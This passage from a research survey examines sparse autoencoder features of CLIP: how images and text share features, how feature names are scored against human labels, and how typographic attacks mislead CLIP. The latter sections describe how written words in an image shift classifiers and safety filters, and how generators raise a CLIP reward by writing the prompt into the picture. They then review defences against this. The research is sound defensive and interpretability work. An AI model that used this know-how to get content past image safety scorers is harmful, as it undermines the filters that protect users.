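λ Σᵢ √(wᵢ² + uᵢ²)

If the image has a coefficient of 0.6 on one feature and the caption has 0.6 on another, the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. If both use the same feature, the sum is √(0.6² + 0.6²), or about 0.85, so sharing a feature lowers the penalty. The SAE also learns separate offsets for images and texts, so the features don't have to represent the constant difference between them. Finally, at each training step, a random mask hides the same fifth of the features from both members of a pair, which forces training to use features that would otherwise stay dead.

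The researchers trained 8,192 features on CC3M with CLIP ViT-B/16 and allowed 32 active features per input. To test whether images and text share features, they assigned each image to the class whose name had the most similar coefficients, instead of comparing embeddings. If every feature were active only for images or only for text, all the similarities would be zero and classification would be impossible.

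| Coefficients from | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK SAE | 0.657 | 0.418 | 0.303 |
| With the group-sparse penalty | 0.808 | 0.526 | 0.354 |
| With the penalty and the mask | 0.842 | 0.554 | 0.373 |
| Original CLIP embeddings | 0.916 | 0.687 | 0.686 |

The penalty accounts for most of the gain. The SAE was not trained on these datasets, so the shared features carry some meaning beyond the pairs it learned from. On ImageNet its accuracy was only about half of CLIP's, so the features of a picture and those of its class name often fail to match when the distinctions are fine. Kaushik and colleagues report 0.185 on ImageNet for MSAE, but the comparison puts MSAE at a disadvantage because its training included neither captions nor lists this short.

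Nearest-word names should be more reliable when images and text share directions more closely. Kaushik and colleagues give an example from a blond-hair classifier in which the names fitted better, but they did not check names across the whole dictionary against human-labelled images.

### Active on both sides, with different meanings

A feature that both images and texts activate can still represent different concepts in each. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) measured how often this happens, using SAEs trained on four internal layers of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes image patches and words together. One feature was active on pictures of pugs and on the word "umpire". Another was active on pictures of city skylines and on descriptions of Pomeranian dogs.

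The structured SAE is designed to give visual features clearer meanings. It first groups neighbouring patches that the model's attention links, so each group roughly covers one object. One penalty discourages a feature from being active in several groups, and another encourages the patches in a group to use the same few features. Both penalties apply only to images. A vision-language model described the image regions that activated each feature, and a language model summarised the feature's image side and text side and judged whether they matched.

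The table gives percentages for the ordinary SAE first, then the structured one. The last column, the product of the other two, is the percentage of all interpretable features that had the same meaning on both sides.

| Layer | Active on images and text | Of these, meanings match | Shared in both senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77 → 72 | 29 → 34 | 23 → 24 |
| 10 | 77 → 48 | 33 → 37 | 25 → 18 |
| 15 | 68 → 40 | 32 → 35 | 22 → 14 |
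| 20 | 66 → 55 | 31 → 32 | 20 → 18 |

The structured SAE made features active on both sides more likely to match, but it left fewer of them, and the proportion of features with a truly shared meaning fell in three of the four layers. More important for naming, only about a third of the features that looked shared in either SAE had matching meanings. Like CFM, the method works on patches, so it does not transfer directly to a CLIP-based scorer, but the same check would be easy to run on the shared features of an aligned or group-sparse SAE for CLIP.

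### An artefact of training or a property of CLIP

For ordinary concepts such as dogs and colours, there is a strong case that the split between image and text features is an artefact of the method. On artificial data, an ordinary SAE learned separate image and text features for concepts that were constructed to be shared. A small change in the cut-off can turn a neutral direction into an image-only feature. Alignment made CLIP's features much more shared with almost no loss in reconstruction, and even the choice between matching pursuit and TopK changed the results.

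Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers count shared features. Papadimitriou and colleagues weight features by energy and find almost none that images and text share. Kaushik and colleagues count a feature as shared if at least one image and one text among 10,000 pairs activate it. By that rule, an ordinary SAE trained on MSCOCO had 5,364 shared features out of 8,192, and the group-sparse SAE with masking had 6,909. This rule counts a feature that is active on a thousand photographs and a single caption as shared, while the energy measure treats it as an image feature.

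The split is partly real, however. The modality gap exists in the embeddings before anyone trains an SAE, and the image and text embeddings are still distributed differently after centring. Photographs have properties such as cropping that captions seldom mention, and CLIP encodes some of them. An SAE with no image-only features would misrepresent this part of the embedding.

The aligned and group-sparse SAEs cannot show how much images and text share, because their training rewards sharing. One could test for this effect by training them on real embeddings with the captions shuffled, so that each image is paired with an unrelated text. Any sharing that remained would come from the penalty. Until someone runs such a test, the safest names are those of common features that recur across seeds and whose images and texts have the same meaning. A rare or image-only feature may matter just as much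 to a scorer, but it has to be named by looking at images.

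## Whether named features match what people label in images

A feature can recur in every training run, have the same meaning for images and text, and still have the wrong label. Naming a feature "swimwear" implies that the images activating it look alike, that it is active on all pictures of one concept people would label and on few others, and that "swimwear" is the right word for that concept. A feature active only on red bikinis at the beach meets the first condition but misses most swimwear. A feature active on every beach scene may also have similar images, and "swimwear" may even describe its strongest examples, but the name is wrong because the feature is also active on beach scenes without swimwear.

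### How alike a feature's images are

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measure the similarity of a feature's images with a monosemanticity score. A feature is monosemantic if it stands for a single concept. They embed a large set of images with a separate reference encoder and compute the cosine sₙₘ for every pair of images. They also rescale the feature's coefficients to run from 0 to 1, which gives each image n a weight aₙ. The score is the weighted average of the cosines over all pairs of different images:

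MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Suppose two koala pictures have weights of 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with each other, while a picture of a ruler has a weight of 0.1 and a cosine of 0.1 with each koala. The score is then (0.8 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 1.2, or about 0.68. The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, which would give a feature active on few images a score of almost zero. Pach and colleagues report scores of up to 1, so they presumably used the total weight.

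Sparse autoencoders were trained on ImageNet embeddings from CLIP ViT-L/14, with about 20 active features per image. These features were compared with the embeddings' individual coordinates. The main reference encoder was DINOv2, which was trained on images without text. The calculation was repeated with a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B.

| Units | Average (DINOv2) | Best (DINOv2) | Average (CLIP) | Best (CLIP) |
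|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 coordinates of the embedding | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka SAE, 768 features | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Matryoshka SAE, 3,072 features | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Matryoshka SAE, 49,152 features | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

With equal numbers of units, about 90 per cent of the SAE features scored higher than the coordinates. The best features were very consistent, but the average feature was much less consistent. Stricter sparsity raised the average but worsened reconstruction. An SAE with one active feature per image averaged 0.37 and explained 31 per cent of the variance, while one with 50 averaged 0.07 and explained 75 per cent.

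The coordinates were almost certain to lose this comparison because each has some value on every image. After rescaling, most images get middling weights, so the score comes out close to the average similarity of the whole collection. With CLIP as the reference encoder, that average is about 0.48, close to the 0.47 that Liang and colleagues measured between CLIP image embeddings. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the same pattern for embeddings of places on Earth, where the raw dimensions scored no better than a feature equally active everywhere. An SAE with a frozen decoder achieved 83 to 87 per cent of the trained SAEs' gain over that baseline, so most of the gain came from having few active features rather than from learning the directions.

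### People and encoders as judges of similarity

To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed 1,000 pairs of image grids to 71 online workers. Each grid contained the 16 images with the highest coefficients for one feature or coordinate, and the workers chose the grid that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority of three answers matched the score's ranking in 79 per cent of cases. The match rate was about 56 per cent, barely better than guessing, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and above 90 per cent for the largest differences.

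The study supports using the score to measure how similar a feature's most strongly activating images are. The workers did not see images that activated the feature more weakly, or images of the same concept that did not activate it. A feature active on only two near-identical photographs would score close to 1.

Using an image encoder to determine which images count as alike also makes the evaluation partly circular. If the encoder is another CLIP model, it learned from captions in the same way as the model under study. SpLiCE, for example, listed "doll" for photographs of people in kimonos. If both CLIP models embed dolls and kimonos close together, a feature that mixes them will get a high score, even though a person would say it confuses two different things.

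Scoring with DINOv2 avoids the shared training, but DINOv2 has its own standard of similarity. A cake, a greeting card and a bunch of balloons look different, so a good "birthday" feature could score low. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) objects more generally that the score depends on the encoder and its geometry. In the human study, workers agreed with the CLIP-based scores about as often as with the DINOv2-based ones, so the choice of encoder made little difference to the ranking. But the absolute scores can differ greatly between encoders; the same coordinates scored 0.01 with one and 0.48 with the other.

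### Matching features with human annotations

Human labels give a standard that does not depend on another encoder. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used labels from CUB, which has 312 bird attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO, which has 80 kinds of object. They trained four types of SAE on image-level vectors from CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINOv2, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features.

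They count a feature as active if its coefficient is above zero and compare the active images with the labelled ones. Precision is the share of active images that have the label, and recall is the share of labelled images on which the feature is active. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The simplest procedure matches each label with the feature that has the highest F1. But an SAE may split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies, or divide a concept among several specialised features. Klotz and colleagues therefore also match labels with small groups of features. They pick the feature that fits the label best, set aside the labelled images it covers, and look for another feature that fits the remainder, stopping after three features or when F1 no longer improves. The group counts as active when any of its features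 is active. They recommend favouring precision over recall at each step, because later features can cover the images that earlier ones missed.

A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a feature that matches a label by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the F1 of an untrained SAE of the same size. They also train a linear probe for each label as an upper reference.

Groups of features matched the labels better than single features did for every type of SAE. With groups of up to ten features per label, a Matryoshka SAE on COCO scored 0.34 above the untrained baseline when it had 256 features in total and 0.40 above when it had 2,048. Combining the ten best individual matches gave only 0.08 and 0.16, because the extra features added false positives. All the CLIP-based SAEs scored well below the linear probes.

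A scorer with a linear head can use any attribute that a linear probe can read from the embedding, even if the SAE has no feature for it. So an auditor who finds no feature for an attribute cannot conclude that the score ignores it.

Klotz and colleagues also computed the monosemanticity score for trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. The average score was similar for all three, whereas F1 was clearly lower without training. Pach and colleagues did not intend the score to be averaged over all features, but the result suggests that a high average is poor evidence that an SAE has learned anything.

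A group can still match a label because it responds to something that often appears with the labelled object, as tennis courts do with tennis balls. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to change one attribute of a bird or remove one kind of object from a scene. After checks, 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes remained. Their TAPAScore is the average change in the group matched to the added attribute minus the average change in the group matched to the removed one. A group that becomes active counts as +1 and one that becomes inactive as −1, so a perfect score is 2 for birds and 1 for scenes, where the edits only remove objects.

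The untrained SAE and random activations scored near zero. Among trained SAEs, bigger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded worse to the edits. For TopK on birds, F1 rose with dictionary size up to 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Some of the extra matches must therefore have relied on context. Groups for attributes that the edit should have left unchanged also changed state in 21 per cent of cases for birds and 12 per cent for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but it would be a substantial error in an audit of individual images. Faulty edits may explain part of it, since people rejected about a tenth of the bird pairs that the automatic filter had passed when they rechecked them blind.

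### Which concepts the features miss

In the examples Klotz and colleagues show, the features matched to giraffes, cone-shaped bills and brown upper parts had correct top images, but other examples suggest several kinds of failure. None of the top four images for purple underparts, which are rare in the collection, showed them. For orange upper parts, three of the four images showed birds with orange underparts, so the features represented the colour but not its place on the body. The feature matched to "sports ball" was active on tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. Some apparent errors were labelling mistakes. For example, one bird had a visibly striped breast but was not labelled as having one.

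*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) reports results for a wider range of concepts. Choi and Lim applied an SAE to CLIP ViT-L/14 patch representations and averaged each feature's coefficients over the image. For each label, they used training images to choose the best single feature and cut-off, then measured F1 on other images.

| Kind of concept | F1 |
|---|---|
| Objects | 0.83 |
| Facial attributes | 0.81 |
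| Backgrounds | 0.78 |
| Actions | 0.78 |
| Textures | 0.57 |
| Emotions | 0.55 |

Features matched textures and emotions much less well than objects, which Choi and Lim attribute to limits in what CLIP encodes. Textures and emotions could both easily influence a judgement of beauty. The figures are also optimistic for an auditor without labels, because the feature and the cut-off were chosen using labels. They show that a suitable feature often exists, but not whether an automatic naming method would find it.

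The two evaluations differ too much to compare directly. Klotz and colleagues count even the weakest activation as a detection, and trained each SAE only on the collection they tested it on. Some of the larger bird dictionaries showed signs of overfitting. An SAE trained on millions of varied pictures might match their labels better.

### A precise feature that misses most cases

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 images, of which 1,000 show swimwear. A feature named "swimwear" is active on 210 images, and 200 of those do show swimwear. Then

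precision = 200 / 210 = 0.95

recall = 200 / 1,000 = 0.20

F1 = 2 × 0.95 × 0.20 / (0.95 + 0.20) = 0.33

The feature looks excellent judging by its top images, and its monosemanticity score could be high. Someone has to label images on which the feature is inactive to find the 800 pictures it missed.

Suppose that swimwear raises a linear safety score by 0.6 on all 1,000 pictures, and that the feature contributes 0.6 wherever it is active. The feature's average contribution over the collection is 210 × 0.6 / 10,000, or about 0.013. The true average effect of swimwear is 1,000 × 0.6 / 10,000 = 0.06, nearly five times as large, so the auditor would mistake a major influence for a minor one. On the 800 missed pictures, the decomposition assigns the effect to other features, such as "beach" or "bikini", or leaves it in the residual.

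Deleting the feature would correct 200 of the 1,000 scores and wrongly lower ten others. If the 200 are mostly images of bikinis on beaches and the other 800 are mostly images of swimmers in pools, the deletion would also create a difference between two groups that the scorer had scored alike.

The feature's high precision may not hold for other images. It activated wrongly on 10 of the 9,000 pictures without swimwear. In a collection with only 10 swimwear pictures among 10,000, the same error rates would give 2 correct activations and about 11 false ones, a precision of 15 per cent. An auditor therefore needs labels for a sample of the images the scorer receives.

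### Whether the name predicts the activations

The evaluations against labels start from a known concept and look for a matching feature, whereas an auditor usually starts from a feature and its name. To test the name directly, an auditor can ask someone who knows only the name to predict where the feature is active. The checks that MSAE's valid names passed compare directions with words, so they do not test this.

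In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) automated such a test for SAEs on patches. A vision-language model describes parts of images. A language model infers a feature's concept from the descriptions of five images that strongly activate it, then uses that concept to predict the feature's activations on ten other images, half of them random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

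Over 27 combinations of SAE, encoder and dataset, this score was unrelated to monosemanticity. The combination with the highest average monosemanticity, 0.11, had an average correlation of only 0.16, while the one with the highest correlation, 0.43, had a monosemanticity of 0.001. None of the encoders was CLIP. The written descriptions can also lose visual detail, so a feature with a low correlation may still have a clear concept. Scores based on the language model's predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with those based on people's predictions, but this comparison used only 14 images and had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87.

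Names can also improve when the model that writes them gets more context. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, gave that model each image along with a question and answer about it. CLIP then ranked the feature's own name first for its images 45 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for an earlier method. Their SAE was on LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images. Using CLIP to rank names for its own features would again be circular.

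### Local patches and the whole image

Even a name that predicts activations well can fail to identify what the feature responds to. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) point out that a "dog" feature may combine evidence from the whole animal or respond mainly to the texture of fur. They use the term "information scope" for the area over which a feature gathers evidence. If an aesthetic head scores images higher for a "dog" feature that represents fur, a fur coat could also raise the score.

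Their measure, the Contextual Dependency Score (CDS), uses two crops of the same picture, shifted by one patch. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, but their positions and surroundings differ slightly. For each feature, Ro and colleagues take the five images that activate it most and map its coefficients over the shared patches in both crops. They scale each map to add up to 1 and compute the earth mover's distance, the least amount of movement needed to turn one map into the other:

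CDS = average of EMD(map 1, map 2) / D

D is the diagonal of the shared grid. A low CDS means that the activation stays on the same content after a tiny shift, which suggests that the feature relies on local evidence. A high CDS means that the activation moves elsewhere, which Ro and colleagues take as a sign that the feature depends on the wider image. High-CDS features are mainly active on outlier patches, a few patches with unusually large vectors in which CLIP seems to collect information about the whole image.

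In three CLIP models, 15 to 32 per cent of the features had a high CDS. Ro and colleagues subtracted each group's contribution from the patch vectors and trained new linear probes. The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet and percentage overlap between predicted and true regions for segmentation.

| CLIP model and task | Original | High-CDS features removed | Low-CDS features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
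| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 74.8 | 75.5 | 64.9 |
| ViT-L/14, ImageNet | 80.8 | 81.3 | 78.3 |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, ImageNet | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.9 |
| ViT-B/16, segmentation | 25.9 | 26.0 | 11.7 |
| ViT-L/14, segmentation | 26.7 | 26.4 | 13.9 |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, segmentation | 24.9 | 24.0 | 15.5 |

Segmentation, which assigns every part of a picture to a category, got much worse without the local features. Classification with the 336-pixel model improved when either group was removed, so the high-CDS features alone can identify objects well in that model.

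The distinction matters for composition, which includes a picture's balance, the position of its subject and the amount of empty space. These depend on relations between distant parts of the picture, so a feature that responds to one patch at a time cannot represent them. If a feature's top images are all well-centred portraits, someone might name it "centred composition" even though it responds to skin or eyes. A heat map may not show what the feature responds to, because for a high-CDS feature the highlighted patch can be an arbitrary place where CLIP stores information about the whole picture.

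A high CDS does not show that a feature represents composition either. Ro and colleagues did not test composition, and the top images for many of the high-CDS features they display have no clear common theme. Their SAEs also work on patches, like CFM's, whereas a scorer receives a single embedding, which has no map across patches to compare. To test a feature of that embedding, one could move the subject within the frame while keeping the objects and lighting the same. The coefficient of a feature for centred composition should then change, while that of a feature for faces should not.

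## Written text in images

Written text is easier to test than composition, because an experimenter can add a word to a photograph and leave the rest unchanged. CLIP often identifies the image by the added word instead of the object. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes OpenAI's best-known example, in which CLIP mistook an apple for an iPod because of a handwritten "iPod" note. The word "pizza" likewise made CLIP classify a dog as a pizza. Researchers call this a typographic attack, but the images that scorers process can also contain text without any attacker, such as watermarks, logos, captions and signs.

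### Why CLIP reads

CLIP learns by matching images to captions, and captions often repeat words that are visible in the image. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) used a text detector on the two billion images of LAION-2B, the training set of many open CLIP models. About 55 per cent of the images contained text, and a third of all images shared at least one word with their caption. About 15 per cent of all caption words appeared exactly in the image, or 30 per cent allowing for small spelling differences. A model that can read such words can often pick the right caption without recognising anything else in the picture.

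Lin and colleagues then painted over the text and measured the cosine between image and caption again, using OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The average fell from 0.336 to 0.297. It fell only to 0.326 when they instead painted over the areas where text appeared in other, randomly chosen images, so most of the drop came from losing the text. At CLIP's temperature of 1/100, the difference of 0.029 between the two results changes the odds of one caption over another by a factor of about 17. For some images the cosine rose, because the text had been a distraction.

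The way training data was filtered strengthened the bias towards written text. LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to discard image-caption pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28, so an image that contained the text of its caption was more likely to be kept. Lin and colleagues found that OpenCLIP models trained on this data favoured text even more than OpenAI's did. When they trained new models on subsets with many such images, the models learned to recognise text but lost most of their ability to classify ordinary images.

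CLIP's ability to read text also affects image generators that use CLIP as a reward. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, adjusted generated images to raise their CLIP cosine similarity with a one-word prompt. For prompts such as "peas" and "police", the letters of the word appeared in the picture. Writing the prompt into the image is an easy way to raise such a score.

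### The presence of text and what it says

A scorer can respond to the presence of text or to its content. An aesthetic head might lower the score of every picture with a watermark, regardless of its wording. The Stable Diffusion filter compares images with the text embeddings of words such as "nude", so a poster with that word on it could come closer to the threshold even if it shows no people. Deleting a feature for text in general might correct the watermark error but leave much of the error caused by the word on the poster.

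CLIP can often recognise written strings even when they have no meaning. Materzyńska and colleagues rendered 20,000 English words and 20,000 random strings as images and tested whether CLIP could match each image to its string within each set. It succeeded for 76 per cent of the words and 62 per cent of the random strings. CLIP's image encoder also links written words to the things they name. When each ImageNet class was represented only by a picture of its written name, the encoder assigned 10.6 per cent of photographs to the right class, compared with 0.1 per cent by chance.

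Comparing four versions of an image can separate the effects in a scorer: the original, one with a blank patch, one with scrambled letters, and one with a readable word. The change from the original to the blank patch measures the effect of covering part of the picture. The change from the blank patch to scrambled letters measures the effect of the presence of writing, and the change from scrambled letters to the word measures the effect of its content. The blank patch is needed because some parts of CLIP that respond to added text also respond to empty borders.

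### Ablating text features near the output

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the influence of text by deleting sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Every layer of a vision transformer adds its output to a running vector for each patch and for the class token. These vectors are called the residual stream. They applied an SAE with 49,152 features to the 768-dimensional residual stream of CLIP ViT-B/32, using the last layer for the text experiment.

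They found the text features by comparing two sets of images: ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and the same images with misleading text added. With wⱼ for the coefficient of feature j, they selected every feature that satisfied

average wⱼ with text > average wⱼ without text + τ

with τ = 1. They then added any feature whose direction had a cosine above 0.2 with that of a selected feature, in case the first step had missed some. This gave 495 features, about 1 per cent of the dictionary, and they set all of them to zero.

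The first step favours features for text in general. If a feature for the written word "tiger" has a coefficient of 20, but only on the 1 per cent of images with that word, its average rises by 0.2, far below the threshold. The second step can recover such a feature if its direction is similar to that of a general text feature, but the required cosine is only 0.2. Two directions with that cosine share only 4 per cent of their squared length, so some of the 495 features may mainly represent something other than text.

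The test images came from three existing collections, mostly photographs of objects with misleading words on notes attached to them. Joseph and colleagues compared their method with Defense-Prefix, from Azuma and Matsui (2023), *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*. Defense-Prefix learns an extra token and places it before the class name in the text prompt. The table gives the share of images classified by the object shown rather than the word written on the note.

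| Defence | RTA-100 (1,000 images) | PAINT (110 images) | Materzyńska and colleagues (180 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| SAE features removed | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Removing the features lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 percentage points. The gain on the third collection, about 45 photographs, is convincing, especially because the features were chosen on computer-generated overlays and still worked on handwritten notes. On PAINT, the method corrected about four photographs. Joseph and colleagues count its lead over Defense-Prefix there as a new best result, but the lead is one photograph. More than a quarter of the RTA-100 images were still misclassified with either defence or both.

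These accuracies are also an indirect measure for a scorer, because an image counts as correct once the object's name scores higher than the other candidates, even if the written word still shifts the embedding considerably. A head that outputs a continuous score could be sensitive to that remaining shift. A stricter test would compare the edited embedding of an image containing text with the unedited embedding of the same image without the text.

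### Tracing a similarity score to text

Joseph and colleagues looked for the features of text, whereas Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, started from CLIP's mistakes and looked for the features that caused them. They trained SAEs with 30,000 features, 64 of them active per input, on the class token after the last transformer block. CLIP normalises this vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get the final embedding.

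They estimate how much feature j contributes to the cosine y between an image and a text by multiplying its coefficient by the gradient:

Rⱼ = wⱼ × ∂y/∂wⱼ

This approximates the fall in y if the coefficient were set to zero. When the offset in the normalisation is small, Rⱼ is proportional to

wⱼ × [cos(dⱼ, t) − y × cos(dⱼ, z)]

where t is the text embedding, z is the image embedding, and dⱼ is the feature's direction after the same normalisation and projection. The second term arises because the embedding is rescaled to a fixed length, so more of one feature leaves less room for the others. Take a watermark feature that is perpendicular to the text embedding but has a cosine of 0.4 with the image embedding. If y is 0.3, the bracket equals 0 − 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.12. The watermark lowers the score although it has nothing to do with the prompt.

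In deletion tests on ImageNet, removing features in order of these estimates reduced the cosine faster than removing them in order of activation alone. Some strongly active features contributed nothing to the output or counteracted it.

To find mistakes, Dreyer and colleagues recorded how much each feature normally contributes to an ImageNet class's score on images of that class. They then took images from other classes that scored unusually high for that class and flagged features whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above normal. They checked these by hand and found 232 failure cases in ViT-B/16. Most came from compound names and ambiguous words, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. Text in the image caused 21 of the failures. Because ImageNet consists mostly of photographs of objects, this count doesn't estimate how often text misleads a scorer on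 web images or posters.

Some of their SAE features represent the presence of text, including one for image captions and one for watermarks. Another represents individual characters, the letter O and the digit 0, and resembles the letter-h feature that Zaigrajew and colleagues found in the final embedding.

Dreyer and colleagues also found that text in images misled classifiers that used the CLIP text embedding of the class name more than linear classifiers trained on labelled CLIP image embeddings. Putting the name in a template and adding a description improved the score for separating real class members from images with misleading text by 0.117, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They suggest that a short word written in an image matches a longer prompt less closely. If so, a filter that stores single words such as "sex" would be especially vulnerable to misleading text, whereas a trained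 head may be safer. But an aesthetic head is trained on ratings, so if raters disliked watermarks, it would learn to respond to them.

### The attention heads that carry text

Researchers can also intervene on attention heads, which let the class token collect information from the patches. Each head assigns weights that total 1 to the patches and the class token itself, then adds up the information it extracts from each in those proportions. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the class token at every layer of five OpenCLIP models to predict either the object or a word written on the image. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the layers. At the last layer, the probes identified the written word more than 99 per cent of the time.

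Hufe and colleagues looked for the heads responsible by printing text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measuring what share of each head's attention to the patches fell on the text. They then tested the heads in order, starting with the highest share, and switched off a head's contribution to the class token if this improved accuracy on images with misleading text. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 images fell by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row brought no improvement. They switched off 8 of 144 heads in ViT-B and 29 of 288 in ViT-L.

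Accuracy on ImageNet-100 images with added text rose by 17 to 22 points. In a CLIP model for skin lesions, misleading text had reduced accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1 to 62.1 per cent, and the method brought it back to 81.4. However, the altered models were much worse at recognising words, with accuracy on a word recognition test falling by 9 to 31 points, depending on the model and the number of candidate words. This is a serious drawback for tasks that require recognising text, such as detecting hateful images that contain slogans.

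Hufe and colleagues also tried detecting the text and blurring it before CLIP received the image. This did better than switching off heads in all five models, with 68.5 against 66.8 per cent in ViT-B and 79.6 against 68.8 in ViT-G, and changed accuracy on ordinary images by at most 0.3 points. Blurring has to be repeated for every image, but it needs no access to CLIP's internals and works with any scorer. Comparing scores before and after blurring also directly tests whether the scorer depends on text.

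### A dictionary for each head

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, use sparse dictionaries to choose the heads. They train transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a later vector instead of reconstructing their input, on the last fifth of the layers of five OpenCLIP models. Each transcoder has a separate encoder for each attention head, so every feature belongs to exactly one head. A shared decoder predicts the combined contribution of all the heads in a layer to the residual stream.

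Two scores separate attention heads that handle text from those that handle objects. One is a feature's clarity score, the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the images that activate the feature most. Text features have low clarity scores because images with writing on them can otherwise be very different.

The text attribution score measures whether a feature draws on the text in the image. Liu and colleagues shrink each image, print a word in the strip this leaves free, and compute how much more attention to each patch would raise the feature's activation. For patch p this is

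aₚ × (gₚ − Σ aq gq)

where aₚ is the head's attention to the patch, gₚ is how strongly the patch's content supports the feature, and the sum runs over all patches and the class token. They keep the positive values and average them over the text patches (T) and over the other patches (O). The score is T / (T + O). If T is 0.03 and O is 0.01, the feature scores 0.75.

Each head's score is the average over its features. Liu and colleagues count heads as text heads if they have unusually low clarity or unusually high text attribution for their layer. In those heads, they cut the class token's attention to all patches. The table shows their results as percentages, averaged over the five models. ImageNet-100-Text-D contains images to which an image editor added signs, speech balloons, watermarks and other text.

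| Method | Ordinary ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues | ImageNet-100-Text-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 70.9 | 63.7 | 71.4 |
| Heads chosen by clarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 70.9 | 82.4 | 75.3 |
| Heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 71.6 | 75.8 | 76.7 |

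The largest gain was 46.9 points, using the clarity score with ViT-H/14 on the collection of Materzyńska and colleagues, where accuracy rose from 39.4 to 86.2 per cent. This was the best result among twenty combinations of model and test set for that score, and the collection has fewer than 200 photographs. On ImageNet-100-Text-D, the clarity score raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points.

Liu and colleagues report that accuracy on ordinary images falls by up to 1 per cent, but this is true only on average. In the largest model, ViT-bigG/14, choosing heads by clarity lowered it by 3.3 points. A variant that cuts a head's attention only when the head's output is unusually large reduced this loss to 0.4 points and kept most of the gain in accuracy on images with misleading text. Neither score needs class labels, but Liu and colleagues needed them to tune the variant's threshold for accuracy on those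 images.

Switching off the same number of randomly chosen late heads changed accuracy on images with text by −5 to +8 points on average, depending on the model, so the choice of heads matters. The dictionary matters less. Liu and colleagues measured how well several rankings of heads correlated with the improvement from suppressing each head alone. Ranking heads directly by gradients, without a dictionary, gave correlations of 0.65 in ViT-B/16 and 0.40 in ViT-H/14, better than the 0.57 and 0.35 for text attribution with the dictionary. Only the clarity score clearly benefited from separate encoders, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.40, against 0.49 and 0.12 for an ordinary dictionary of equal size.

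The intervention also removes whole heads rather than editing individual features. It is strong evidence that a few late heads bring text into CLIP's output, but weaker evidence that the dictionary's directions are correct. Joseph and colleagues tested feature directions more directly. The two sets of results can't be ranked because they come from different CLIP models with different starting accuracies.

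The heads seem to respond to writing in general. Scrambled letters gave almost the same ranking of heads as real words in ViT-B/16 (correlation 0.98) and a similar ranking in ViT-H/14 (0.79). Individual features within the heads are more specific. When Liu and colleagues printed 100 words on a set of images, 69 per cent of the text features in one layer of ViT-B/16 had the same word on at least five of their top ten images. Switching off a head therefore removes information about both whether an image contains text and what the text says, while deleting a feature might remove a single word.

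### Why text features look incoherent

The clarity score is nearly the same measure as the monosemanticity score of Pach and colleagues, which also rates a feature by the similarity of its images. Liu and colleagues use low scores to find text, whereas others take them as a sign that a feature has no clear meaning. Two text features in ViT-B/16 had clarity scores of 0.23 and 0.27, compared with 0.70 and 0.72 for two object features shown with them. The top images of the text features included product labels, books, watermarks and engraved plaques. A person can easily see that these all contain text, but an average over whole-image embeddings hardly reflects it.

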